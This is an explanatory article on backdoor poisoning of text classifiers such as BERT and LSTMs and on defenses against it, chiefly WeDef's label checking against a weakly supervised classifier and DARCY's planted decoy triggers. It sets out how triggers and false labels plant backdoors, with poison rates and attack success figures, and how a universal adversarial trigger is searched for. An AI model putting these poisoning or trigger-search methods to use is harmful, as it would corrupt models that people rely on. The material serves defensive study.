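# Relabelling as a defense against backdoored training data: WeDef, DARCY and related methods

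## Backdoors that enter through training labels

A backdoor is a rule hidden in a trained model. On ordinary inputs the model behaves as its owner expects, but when an input contains a particular word, sentence or visual pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. The models at risk here are classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. The target class is the one the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. In *BadNets*, an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever a certain sticker was on the sign.

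Backdoors usually enter through the training data. A classifier learns from examples paired with labels, which its owner often gets from crowd workers, the open web or another model. An attacker who controls a few of these pairs can put a trigger into the inputs and give them the wrong label. The false label teaches the classifier to associate the trigger with that label, but it is also evidence of tampering that a family of defenses uses. WeDef and DARCY, two systems for text classifiers, both involve labels, but they use them very differently and counter different attacks.

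### A film-review classifier with a backdoor

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. An attacker picks 500 of the negative reviews, inserts the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" somewhere in each, and changes their labels to "positive". The other 9,500 reviews keep their original text and correct labels. Somebody then trains a sentiment classifier on the whole set.

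Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, ran nearly the same experiment on IMDb film reviews, but added the altered reviews to the 10,000 originals instead of swapping them in. Their classifier was an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads text in sequence. With 500 altered reviews and the same five-word sentence, it scored 84.1% on ordinary test reviews, against 84.5% for a classifier trained without the altered reviews, and it classified 98.6% of negative reviews as positive when they contained the sentence. With 100 altered reviews, the attack succeeded between 82% and 95% of the time, depending on the length of the trigger sentence. With 50, it succeeded between 58% and 78% of the time.

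Ordinary training produces this result without any flaw in the procedure. Training looks for the weights θ that make the total loss small:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a review, $y_i$ its supplied label, and $L$ a penalty that grows as the model's prediction departs from that label. The sum treats correct and false labels alike. A model that judged only by sentiment would be penalised on all 500 altered reviews. It could in principle memorise them one at a time, but relying on the inserted sentence is a much simpler way to fit them all. Because every review that contains the sentence otherwise reads as negative, the model can fit the labels this way only if it gives the sentence more weight than the rest of the text, and this learned weighting is the backdoor.

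He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, treat the trigger as an extreme case of a familiar problem. Models take whatever shortcut the data allow: classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another have learned to answer "contradiction" at the sight of words like "nobody" and "never", with no attacker involved. To measure how strongly a feature $a$ (a word, say) points to a label $y$, they use a z-score,

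$$z = \frac{\hat p(y \mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1-p(y))/n}}$$

where $\hat p(y \mid a)$ is the share of texts containing the feature that have the label, $p(y)$ is the label's share of the whole training set, and $n$ is the number of texts containing the feature. In the review example all 500 reviews with the trigger sentence have the label "positive", while 5,500 of the 10,000 reviews do overall. That gives (1 − 0.55) / √(0.55 × 0.45 / 500), or about 20. Across several datasets He and colleagues found that inserted triggers stood far outside the range of ordinary words.

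Normal testing doesn't reveal the backdoor, because ordinary test reviews do not contain the sentence that sets off the rule. Gu and colleagues assumed a user who checks accuracy on held-out data and accepts any model that passes, as a backdoored model does. Backdoors can also evade this check in other kinds of classifier besides neural networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) included logistic regression and random forests among its classifiers, and found that poisoning a dataset of handwritten digits changed clean accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Across all its backdoor conditions, which also covered images of clothing, the attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of triggered inputs.

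### Three measurements

Because one test score hides the problem, research on backdoors reports three numbers. The poison rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered:

$$\text{poison rate} = \frac{\text{altered training examples}}{\text{all training examples}}$$

In the review example it is 500 / 10,000, or 5%. (Dai and Chen also call their setting 5%, dividing by the original 10,000. Counting the added reviews in the denominator would make it 4.8%.)

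Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test inputs that the model $f$ classifies correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}|}{|\{\text{all test inputs}\}|}$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class $c$. Writing $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{i : y_i \neq c \ \text{and}\ f(T(x_i)) = c\}|}{|\{i : y_i \neq c\}|}$$

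For the review classifier, the tester inserts the sentence into negative test reviews only and counts how many are classified as positive. Positive reviews are left out because classifying them as positive is no evidence that the trigger worked. Some papers don't state this restriction. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that covers the whole test set. On a balanced two-class task, that formula would count nearly half the inputs as successful attacks even if the trigger had no effect. Other papers restrict the count further, to a single source class. ASRs from different papers are comparable only if their denominators match.

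### Why the attack success rate does not fall to zero

A classifier trained without any poisoned examples will still misclassify some inputs as the target class, and these errors count toward the attack success rate (ASR). If it mistakes 15 in every 100 negative reviews for positive ones, it will do roughly the same after someone inserts an irrelevant sentence about a 3D movie, so its ASR will be about 15% even though it has no backdoor.

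*WeDef* (Jin, Wang and Shang, 2022) makes this precise by defining a benign model as one whose predictions do not change when the trigger is added, so that $f(T(x)) = f(x)$. The ASR of such a model is the rate at which it mistakes other classes for the target. With two classes, and errors spread evenly between them, that rate equals one minus the clean accuracy. On IMDb, a classifier trained on clean data reached 84.6% accuracy, which predicts an ASR of 15.4%, and the measured ASR was 16.7%. The same architecture trained on poisoned data reached 84.9% accuracy and an ASR of 100%. With more than two classes, a benign model's ASR tends to be lower, since only some of the errors fall in the target class; on a four-class news dataset, the clean-trained model's ASR was about 3%.

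The floor also depends on which classes the attacker picks. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) measured it on small photographs. A model trained on clean data classified triggered trucks as deer 0.1% of the time and triggered dogs as cats 6.1% of the time, because dogs look more like cats than trucks look like deer.

Some triggers raise the attack success rate (ASR) even on a model that was never poisoned. Inserting a few odd words leaves the rest of a review unchanged, but using a writing style as the trigger means rewriting the whole review, for instance as poetry. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested style attacks on models trained only on clean data and found that they "succeeded" around 80% of the time or more. Some of the rewritten texts were so unlike the training data that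 the model misclassified them. In others, the rewriting had changed the sentiment, so the attacker's label was now correct. Shen and colleagues therefore propose reporting the difference between the poisoned model's ASR and the clean model's. The table gives this difference for BERT, a language model, on film reviews. SST-2 is a collection of short review snippets.

| Trigger | Dataset | ASR, clean-trained model | ASR, poisoned model | Difference (points) | Source |
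|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | IMDb | 16.7% | 100% | 83.3 | Jin and colleagues |
| Inserted words | SST-2 | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 | Shen and colleagues |
| Fixed sentence structure | SST-2 | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 | Shen and colleagues |
| Poetic style | SST-2 | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 | Shen and colleagues |

A defense that leaves an ASR of 17% on IMDb may therefore have removed the whole backdoor, while the same ASR on trucks and deer would mean that much of it survives. Jin and colleagues describe the clean-trained model's ASR as a lower bound for any defense, which is a little too strong. In their results, one classifier trained from class names alone had an ASR of 2.1% on SST-2, against 12.7% for the clean-trained model. They attribute such cases to fluctuation on a small dataset, but this classifier's clean accuracy was only 78%, and they note elsewhere that the weak model tends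 to predict one label on SST-2. ASR has to be read together with clean accuracy, because a classifier that labels nearly everything negative will have a very low ASR but be of little use.

### Dirty-label, clean-label and label-only attacks

The review example is a dirty-label attack: the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and changes their labels to the target class.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters examples but keeps labels that look correct. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAGE* that these examples pass inspections that would immediately expose a changed label, because the label still matches the visible content.

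In a label-only attack, the attacker changes labels but leaves the inputs unchanged, so the trigger never appears in the training data. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They chose the labels so that training on them would imitate training on backdoored images. The attack reached an ASR of 99.4% and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8%.

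### What a defender can do with a suspect label

If a defender suspects some of the 10,000 reviews, the simplest response is to delete them along with their labels. Deletion makes the trigger rarer but doesn't weaken its link to the target class, so removing only some of the altered reviews may not stop the attack. If the defender deletes 400 of the 500 altered reviews, the remaining 100 are all still labelled "positive", and Dai and Chen reached an ASR of at least 82% with a hundred altered reviews.

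If the defender instead keeps those 400 reviews and changes their labels back to "negative", the trigger sentence appears in 400 negative reviews and 100 positive ones, so it no longer predicts the target class. The relabelled reviews are now evidence against the backdoor rule. However, a person or a model has to supply the new labels. A model's labels, called pseudo-labels, will include some mistakes, and a model that has already learned the backdoor will label these reviews "positive" again.

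A more cautious defender can withhold the label, keeping the text for training methods that learn from unlabelled examples. Or the defender can leave the label in place and make it count for less. Reweighting gives each example a weight $w_i$ in the training loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

A weight of zero has the same effect as deletion, and a weight of one changes nothing. A defender who is unsure can choose a value in between, but this also lets some of the false signal through.

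The remaining option is to add falsely labelled examples on purpose. A defender who plants a trigger this way knows what it is and how the model responds to it, and can use that knowledge to catch an attacker or study the model's behavior.

Whichever operation the defender chooses, they will sometimes be wrong to suspect an example. Han and colleagues list three requirements for a method that discards data: the attack should fail, accuracy should stay close to that of training on clean data, and few examples should be discarded. Discarding almost everything meets only the first requirement, while a method that discards nothing may meet the other two but leaves the attack intact.

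### Keeping a trigger out and taking it out

When a defender acts matters as much as which operation they choose. If they clean all the false labels out of the data before training, learning the trigger rule doesn't reduce the loss, so there is no backdoor to remove afterwards. This requires access to the training data and the means to train on it.

Once a model has learned a backdoor, the backdoor is stored in its weights along with everything else it has learned, and further training on clean data may not remove it. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored classifier of American road signs to recognise Swedish ones, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

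Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a behavior, can also fail in a way that standard measurements miss. One common method, gradient ascent, trains the model to do badly on the poisoned examples, so that the trigger stops leading to the target class. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) show from the gradient that each step lowers the model's score for the target class and raises its scores for the others, so the trigger can end up making the model predict a different class. In the review example, the only other class is "negative", so the sentence about the 3D movie might now turn positive reviews negative. Clean accuracy and the original ASR, which counts only negative reviews, would still look good. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger.

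WeDef is a preventive defense. It compares each supplied label with the prediction of a classifier trained without those labels, uses the disagreements to filter out suspect examples, and trains a final model on the rest. It is at best loosely a relabelling method, because it leaves the labels of the remaining examples unchanged. Jin and colleagues state that it does not work against clean-label attacks.

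Le, Park and Lee (2020) introduced DARCY in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* as a defense against universal adversarial triggers. It does not remove backdoors. An attacker finds these triggers without poisoning any data, by searching a finished model for phrases that make it err on almost any input. The defender plants decoys for that search to find. In one of the paper's illustrations, the defender adds the decoy phrase "queen gambit" to negative reviews and labels them "positive", just as the attacker does in the review example. A second classifier then checks for inputs that set off the decoy.

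## WeDef: checking labels against a classifier that never saw them

To find the false labels among the 10,000 film reviews, a defender needs to compare each supplied label with one the attacker couldn't influence. A classifier trained on the supplied labels can't provide this, since it would reproduce the attacker's false labels. Han and colleagues raise a similar objection to Deep k-NN, an older method that flags an example when its label differs from the most common label among similar examples. Deep k-NN is a strong baseline against clean-label attacks, but because it relies on the supplied labels, it gives no advantage once the attacker has changed some of them.

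Jin and colleagues get their second opinion from weak supervision, training a classifier from a few seed words or class names instead of labelled examples. This classifier uses the text of all 10,000 reviews, including the poisoned ones, but none of their labels. It is not very accurate, and most of WeDef's five steps compensate for that.

### A classifier built without labels

The first step is to train the weak classifier, which Jin and colleagues tried in two ways. In TwoSeeds, the simpler way, the defender chooses two seed words for each class, such as "good" for positive reviews. Every training text that contains a seed word gets the matching class as its pseudo-label. A model trained on these texts then labels all the others.

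XClass, introduced by Wang, Mekala and Shang (2020) in *X-Class*, needs only the names of the classes. They argued that choosing good seed words takes someone who already knows the texts well. Their method uses BERT to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It describes a class by starting from the class name and adding the most similar words one at a time. It stops at 100 words, or sooner if a new word would change which words belong at the top of the list.

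It then represents each document as a weighted average of its word vectors, giving the most weight to words related to the classes. A plain average groups texts by topic, which is little use when the classes are locations or sentiments. It provisionally assigns each document to the nearest class, then adjusts the groups with a clustering algorithm. Finally, it trains an ordinary classifier on the half of the documents with the most confident assignments.

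On AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes, X-Class scored 85.7%, against 94.0% for a classifier trained on all the correct labels. On Yelp reviews, classified by sentiment, the scores were 90.0% and 95.7%. Although a classifier like this is a poor substitute for one trained on correct labels, it may still be accurate enough to check for wrong labels.

### What agreement does to the poison rate

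In the second step, WeDef compares the weak classifier's prediction for each example with the supplied label, keeps the examples where the two agree, and sets the others aside.

Suppose the weak classifier labels 80% of reviews correctly, with its errors spread evenly over the two classes. Its predictions match the given labels of 7,600 of the 9,500 unaltered reviews. It correctly predicts that 400 of the 500 poisoned reviews are negative, contradicting their given labels, and wrongly predicts that the other 100 are positive. WeDef therefore keeps 7,700 reviews, of which 100 are poisoned, and sets aside 2,300, of which 400 are poisoned and 1,900 are clean. The poison rate is 1.3% among the reviews it keeps and 17.4% among those it sets aside.

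The same bookkeeping works for any dataset. Let $E$ be the poison rate, $\text{Acc}$ the weak classifier's clean accuracy and $\text{ASR}$ its attack success rate. The classifier agrees with the label of a clean example when it is right, and with the label of a poisoned example when it predicts the target class. So the share of the dataset that WeDef keeps is $(1-E)\cdot\text{Acc} + E\cdot\text{ASR}$, and the poison rate of the kept part is

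$$E_{\text{same}} = \frac{E \cdot \text{ASR}}{(1-E)\cdot \text{Acc} + E \cdot \text{ASR}}$$

This is lower than $E$ when ASR is lower than the denominator. The denominator is a weighted average of Acc and ASR, so it is above ASR exactly when Acc is. Hence

$$E_{\text{same}} < E \iff \text{ASR} < \text{Acc}$$

The formula also applies to a backdoored classifier. If that classifier has a clean accuracy of 85% and an ASR of 100%, the poison rate of the agreeing set is 5.8%, higher than the 5% the defender started with.

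The independence assumption rules this case out, because it says that the trigger leaves a benign model's predictions unchanged. Jin and colleagues argue that an attacker has reason to choose a trigger that satisfies this assumption, since a trigger is supposed to look innocent. "Truck" or "phone" could serve as a trigger in sentiment classification, but "happy" or "poor" would interfere with the task. They also argue that a weak classifier is close enough to a benign model, because no false labels were used to train it. With two classes and evenly spread errors, a benign model's ASR is one minus its accuracy, so the condition becomes accuracy above 50%.

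The poison rate depends on how evenly the weak classifier's errors are spread between the labels. A classifier that overuses the label "positive" might be right about 95% of positive reviews but only 55% of negative ones. Its accuracy on a balanced test would be 75%, and its ASR would be 45%. It would keep 225 of the 500 poisoned reviews, giving the agreeing set a poison rate of 3.0%, compared with 1.7% for an unbiased classifier with the same accuracy.

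Jin and colleagues checked the independence assumption on SST-2 by comparing predictions on test texts with and without the trigger. Depending on the type of trigger, 94.4% to 98.0% of XClass's predictions stayed the same when the trigger was added, as did 92.7% to 97.3% of the predictions from TwoSeeds. A classifier trained on clean data was only slightly more stable, at 96.5% to 98.2%.

They also compared the formula's predictions with the poison rates they measured on IMDb and SST-2. For word triggers on IMDb, TwoSeeds left a poison rate of 1.58%, close to the predicted 1.61%. The shortcut of replacing ASR with one minus accuracy was less accurate. For XClass with word triggers on SST-2, it predicted 1.38%, but the measured rate was 0.20%, because XClass favours one label on that dataset.

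The shortcut was also inaccurate for sentence triggers on IMDb, where it predicted 1.59% for TwoSeeds but the true figure was 0.77%. TwoSeeds misclassified 24% of ordinary reviews, so as a benign model it should have had an ASR of about 24%, but its ASR was 12.1%. One possible reason, which Jin and colleagues don't discuss, is that all the poisoned reviews are really negative. If the seed words give most of them the pseudo-label "negative", the weak classifier may learn to associate the trigger sentence with negative reviews. That would break the independence assumption, though in a way that helps the defender.

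### Refinement and the poison detector

The agreeing set still contains 100 poisoned reviews, which could be enough to plant the backdoor. It is also missing 1,900 clean reviews. The weak classifier got these wrong, so they are mostly difficult ones, and a final classifier trained without them will have few difficult cases to learn from.

To recover reviews that were set aside, WeDef's third step trains a new classifier on the agreeing reviews, this time with their supplied labels, and applies it to the rest. Any review whose label matches the new prediction is added to the agreeing set. WeDef does this twice, since Jin and colleagues found that further rounds changed almost nothing.

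This is the first step in which WeDef trains on the supplied labels, some of which are still false. A classifier that learned the trigger would let the poisoned reviews back in, so Jin and colleagues chose one with little capacity to overfit. It uses a BERT model with frozen weights to produce a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), then averages these vectors over the whole text. Training adjusts only a single linear layer that maps this average to a class. A few trigger words should not move the average much in a text of reasonable length.

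In the fourth step, WeDef fine-tunes a full BERT model to detect poisoned text. The earlier steps don't use the fact that the poisoned examples share a trigger. Any trigger that a model can learn as a backdoor, whether it is a word, a sentence or a grammatical structure, is also a pattern that a model can learn to detect. To train the detector, WeDef labels texts still set aside after refinement as "poisoned", and labels twice as many texts from the original agreeing set, before refinement added to it, as "clean".

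Many of these provisional answers are wrong, but the film reviews show why the detector can still work. If we ignore refinement and label all 2,300 set-aside reviews "poisoned" and 4,600 of the agreeing reviews "clean", the trigger sentence appears in 400 "poisoned" reviews and about 60 "clean" ones. So 87% of the reviews that contain it are in the "poisoned" group, compared with only about 30% of those that don't. The simplest rule that fits these answers reasonably well is to call a review poisoned if it contains the trigger sentence and clean if it doesn't, which is the same kind of shortcut that created the backdoor.

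The example also shows the reason for the extra "clean" texts. With equal numbers on both sides, about 46% of the reviews without the trigger would be in the "poisoned" group, which leaves little margin. Too many "clean" texts would be a problem as well, since they bring poisoned ones along with them. Writing $k = \text{Acc}/(1-\text{Acc})$ for the weak classifier's odds of being right, Jin and colleagues find that the ratio $t$ of "clean" to "poisoned" texts should satisfy

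$$1 < t < k^2$$

At 80% accuracy, $k$ is 4, so any ratio up to 16 satisfies the condition. The chosen ratio of 2 satisfies it as long as the weak classifier is right at least 59% of the time.

For a small overall poison rate, the derivation approximates the poison rate as $E/k$ in the kept part and $Ek$ in the set-aside part. In the example, these approximations give 1.25% and 20%, close to the exact 1.3% and 17.4%. At an overall poison rate of 20%, which Jin and colleagues used for one of their attacks, the approximation gives 80% for the set-aside part, but the exact figure is 50%.

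To limit the effect of the wrong answers, WeDef splits the detector's training texts into five parts and trains five detectors, each on four parts, then applies each one only to the part left out of its training. In the fifth and last step, WeDef trains an ordinary classifier on the examples the detectors classified as clean, with their supplied labels. It discards the rejected examples, although it could relabel them with the weak classifier's predictions, as some other methods do.

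### The tests

Jin and colleagues tested WeDef on 45,000 IMDb reviews, 6,919 review snippets from SST-2 and 120,000 articles from AG News. The target class was "positive" for the reviews and "Technology" for the news. They used three kinds of trigger:

- Five ordinary words for each dataset, such as "director" and "actors" for IMDb, at a poison rate of 5%.
- Five short sentences, such as "Let's start at the beginning", also at 5%.
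- A fixed grammatical structure, at 20%. The attacker rewrites each text to open with a subordinate clause, so that "a fun ride" becomes "when you go, it's a fun ride".

The trigger sentences were chosen to sound natural. In a trial on IMDb, sentences to which a language model assigned high probability and sentences that were near-gibberish both had an attack success rate (ASR) of almost 100%.

The choice of words and most of the other settings came from *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021), which had looked for the triggers that are hardest to defend against. Rare words make strong triggers, but they are easy to spot because nearly every text that contains one has the same label. Triggers in a fixed position are also strong but easy to spot. On IMDb, at a poison rate of 0.5%, the word "director" gave an ASR of 99.6% in a fixed position and 22.9% at random positions. Li and colleagues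 settled on words that occur in about 5% of texts, placed them at random positions, and raised the poison rate to compensate.

The final classifier was BERT-base, an early and fairly small version of BERT, limited to 64 tokens per text. IMDb reviews average 231 words, according to *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023), so the limit probably explains why even the classifier trained on clean data got only about 85% of them right.

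### Three defenses built for word triggers

For comparison, Jin and colleagues ran three earlier defenses on the same attacks. All three look for suspicious words.

LFR+R&C first measures the label flip rate (LFR) of every word in the vocabulary on the backdoored model. It inserts the word into 100 clean texts and treats it as a trigger if more than 90% of them flip to the target class. The second stage, remove and compare (R&C), removes the flagged word from each training text that contains it and deletes the text from the training set if the model's prediction changes. In Li and colleagues' tests, the method found every trigger, but on IMDb only 5.6% of the words it flagged were real triggers, and the search took 220 minutes.

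BFClass, Li and colleagues' own method, took 26 minutes on the same data. It picks the most out-of-place word in each training text using ELECTRA, a language model trained to tell which words in a text have been replaced. It counts how often it picks each word in texts with the same label, and compares that count with a threshold, the smallest number of poisoned texts that would make an attack with that word succeed. On IMDb, it picked "director" 393 times, above the threshold of 282, so it treated the word as a trigger. It picked "the" 713 times, but because that word is so common, its threshold was 3,679. BFClass deletes the texts in which a trigger was the most out-of-place word, and runs the remove-and-compare check on the other texts that contain it.

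ONION changes neither the training data nor the model. When a new text arrives, it deletes each word whose removal makes the text much more predictable to the language model GPT-2, then passes the remaining text to the classifier. The backdoor stays in the weights, and ONION only tries to remove the triggers that would activate it. It is also slow. Li and colleagues measured 0.05 IMDb reviews per second with ONION and 68 without it.

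All three did well against word triggers. BFClass did best on the two review datasets, with ASRs of 16.2% on IMDb and 12.0% on SST-2, slightly below those of a classifier trained on clean data. ONION lowered the ASR to 25.2% on IMDb, but on SST-2 it also lowered clean accuracy by about seven points. All three were nearly useless against triggers that were sentences or grammatical structures, with ASRs between 83.5% and 99.9%.

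*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* gives a reason why BFClass fails when the trigger is a sentence. BFClass considers one word per text, and for the trigger sentence "I watched this 3D movie" it always picks the same one, for instance "watched". The other words stay in the text and become the trigger when the classifier is retrained. The remove-and-compare check presumably fails in a similar way, since a backdoored model will often still respond to a trigger sentence with one word missing. When the trigger is a grammatical structure, there is no specific word to find.

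ONION also performed poorly in newer tests. In *BeDKD*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured ASRs on SST-2 with ONION in place of 91.7% for sentence triggers and 90.1% for syntactic triggers. On AG News, the ASRs were 65.8% and 94.9%, respectively. Even with word triggers, the ASR on SST-2 was 49.3%, well above the 27.7% that Jin and colleagues found.

### How well WeDef did

The table compares WeDef with a classifier trained only on the clean examples. Each pair of figures is clean accuracy followed by ASR, in percent.

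| Trigger | Dataset | ASR, no defense | Clean-trained | WeDef with XClass | WeDef with TwoSeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | IMDb | 100 | 84.6 / 16.7 | 83.9 / 20.3 | 83.9 / 25.3 |
| Words | SST-2 | 90.6 | 91.7 / 12.7 | 90.4 / 6.9 | 89.2 / 19.6 |
| Words | AG News | 99.3 | 94.3 / 3.1 | 93.1 / 4.8 | 92.1 / 21.8 |
| Sentences | IMDb | 100 | 84.3 / 14.1 | 83.8 / 19.7 | 83.9 / 34.6 |
| Sentences | SST-2 | 99.9 | 91.3 / 14.9 | 91.1 / 8.5 | 89.1 / 12.1 |
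| Sentences | AG News | 100 | 94.0 / 3.2 | 93.1 / 4.8 | 92.4 / 88.7 |
| Syntactic | IMDb | 99.7 | 84.7 / 16.4 | 84.3 / 15.1 | 83.9 / 31.4 |
| Syntactic | SST-2 | 96.5 | 90.9 / 12.5 | 90.4 / 17.2 | 89.9 / 60.0 |
| Syntactic | AG News | 99.8 | 94.1 / 3.2 | 93.2 / 9.8 | 90.7 / 59.4 |

With XClass, WeDef worked against all three kinds of trigger. Its ASR ranged from 6.5 points below the clean-trained classifier's to 6.6 points above it. For sentence triggers on IMDb, the ASR was 5.6 points above the clean-trained classifier's even though the final training set contained no poisoned reviews, so a gap of this size does not necessarily mean that part of the backdoor survived.

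Clean accuracy fell by between 0.15 and 1.24 points, which is small considering how much data WeDef discards. Across both versions, the final training set held between 75% and 84% of the original data. In the IMDb case just mentioned, it held 76%. WeDef had discarded about 8,400 clean reviews along with the 2,250 poisoned ones, and accuracy fell by half a point. How this compares with other methods depends partly on differences between their tests.

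XClass alone would be a poor replacement for the full WeDef. Its ASR was often low, but its clean accuracy was between 78% and 83%, as much as 14 points below WeDef's. It was also vulnerable to syntactic triggers on AG News, where it assigned 38.9% of the triggered articles from other classes to "Technology", against about 4% with word or sentence triggers. The independence assumption, which Jin and colleagues checked only on SST-2, seems to fail here, perhaps because XClass's clustering picked up the grammatical structure that a fifth of the articles now shared. The full WeDef still brought the ASR down to 9.8%, because the condition for a cleaner set requires only that XClass's ASR be below its accuracy, and 38.9% is well below 79.6%.

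Jin and colleagues also mixed word, phrase, sentence and syntactic triggers in SST-2, at 2.5% each. Without a defense, the ASR was 98.4%. WeDef reduced it to 13.4% with XClass and 12.9% with TwoSeeds, compared with 9.6% for a classifier trained on clean data. The ASR was 30.3% with ONION, 37.5% with BFClass and 69.8% with LFR+R&C.

Jin and colleagues write that the older methods gave no resistance to the sentence and syntactic triggers in this mixture, but the ASRs for ONION and BFClass seem too low for that. If the four kinds of trigger were equally common in the test, a defense with no effect on two of them should have left an ASR of nearly 50%. Either the mixture was uneven or ONION and BFClass had some effect on those triggers.

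### Where it failed

The version with TwoSeeds is much less reliable. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.40 to 3.42 points, and its ASR stayed near 60% or higher in three of the nine settings. The highest was 88.7%, for sentence triggers on AG News.

That case is odd because the ASR rose even though WeDef removed most of the poisoned articles. Refinement and detection reduced the agreeing set's poison rate from 1.54% (roughly 1,470 poisoned articles) to 0.27% (about 255). A classifier trained on the set before these steps had an ASR of 57.2%, and one trained on it afterwards had an ASR of 88.7%. The agreeing set that XClass produced on the same data had about 220 poisoned articles, and a classifier trained on it had an ASR of 4.3%.

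The ASR was 4% in one case and 89% in the other, even though the training sets were almost the same size and contained a similar number of poisoned articles. The same thing happened with syntactic triggers on SST-2. XClass left roughly 300 poisoned snippets in the final set and had an ASR of 17.2%, while TwoSeeds left roughly 360 and had an ASR of 60.0%.

Jin and colleagues do not explain this result. They report a single figure for each setting, so chance may play some part. It may also matter which poisoned texts remain. A negative review that reads much like a positive one does little to train the backdoor, because its wording already partly explains its false label. When a plainly negative review is labelled "positive", only the trigger explains the label. If TwoSeeds let through more reviews of the second kind, the poisoned texts it missed would do more harm. Nobody seems to have tested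 this. Either way, a low poison rate after cleaning is not good evidence that the backdoor is gone. A defender still needs to measure the ASR, which requires knowing the trigger.

Refinement causes part of WeDef's trouble with syntactic triggers on SST-2. Jin and colleagues removed the middle steps of WeDef in turn and retrained the final classifier on SST-2. The accuracy in this table is the mean over the three kinds of trigger.

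| Weak classifier | Steps between agreement and final training | Clean accuracy | ASR, words | ASR, sentences | ASR, syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XClass | None | 88.0% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 15.1% |
| XClass | Detector only | 88.1% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 12.2% |
| XClass | Refinement only | 90.8% | 12.5% | 28.3% | 39.9% |
| XClass | Both | 90.6% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 17.2% |
| TwoSeeds | None | 86.8% | 20.8% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
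| TwoSeeds | Detector only | 87.8% | 18.6% | 16.5% | 44.8% |
| TwoSeeds | Refinement only | 89.4% | 41.1% | 62.9% | 83.3% |
| TwoSeeds | Both | 89.4% | 19.6% | 12.1% | 60.0% |

Refinement accounts for nearly all of the recovered accuracy, close to three points. It also lets poisoned texts back in, raising the ASR by 8 to 37 points when no other step follows it. The frozen BERT model and its single linear layer evidently learn something about the trigger despite the precautions. SST-2 may be an especially hard test because its texts are short, so a trigger makes up more of the average.

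The detector usually reverses the increase in ASR caused by refinement. With TwoSeeds and syntactic triggers, however, refinement raised the ASR from 50.0% to 83.3% and the detector lowered it only to 60.0%, so the classifier was easier to attack than if WeDef had stopped at the first comparison.

On SST-2, the detector alone gave the lowest ASR in five of the six cases, so a defender willing to lose two or three points of accuracy for a lower ASR might do better to skip refinement.

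### Stated limits and later work

Jin and colleagues name several limits besides clean-label attacks, which leave no false label to find. They tested WeDef only on standard text classification datasets. They expect the method to work on other tasks, since the algebra doesn't depend on the task, but they note that the independence it assumes won't always hold in practice. They regard the two cleaning steps as one workable way to reconcile two flawed sets of labels, the weak classifier's and the attacker's, and think there may be more systematic ones.

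They also concede that WeDef takes a lot of computation. It trains a weak classifier, a linear layer for each round of refinement, five BERT detectors and the final BERT classifier. They give no running times. All of this training happens before deployment, so the finished classifier is as fast as any other of its size, while one whose inputs must first pass through ONION is slower.

A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no independent rerun of WeDef. *SLIP* (2025), in a survey of earlier defenses, describes it as a method that cleans the dataset and retrains the model. Wu and colleagues compared their defense with ONION and three other published methods, but not with WeDef. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), which also selects a cleaner subset of the training data, compares its method with SEEP rather than WeDef in its text experiments.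 The evidence for WeDef therefore still comes from the 2022 paper that introduced it, which tested one small language model on three datasets.

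## DARCY and other triggers planted by the defender

WeDef looks for false labels and removes them, but a defender can also add false labels on purpose. Le and colleagues did this in DARCY, presented at a computational linguistics conference in August 2021, to protect a classifier against an attack that does not alter the training data. Later methods also plant triggers to defend against poisoned data. Most of them leave the attacker's backdoor in the weights and try to override it.

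### Finding a trigger in a finished model

Wallace and colleagues published the attack in 2019, and Le and colleagues call it UniTrigger. The attacker has a trained classifier, including its weights, and a collection of texts. They look for a short phrase $S$, a universal adversarial trigger, that pushes texts from every other class into a chosen class $L$:

$$\min_S \; -\sum_{i:\,y_i \neq L} \log f_\theta(S \oplus x_i)_L$$

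Here $S \oplus x_i$ is the text $x_i$ with the phrase $S$ attached to its beginning or end, and $f_\theta(\cdot)_L$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $L$. The search starts from a neutral phrase such as "the the the". It tries replacement words on a small batch of texts, keeps the most promising candidates, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

In the film-review backdoor, the attacker chose the sentence about the 3D movie, and training fitted the weights to it. In this attack, the weights stay fixed, and the attacker searches for a phrase that already works on them. The attack doesn't change the training data, so a label check like WeDef's would find nothing.

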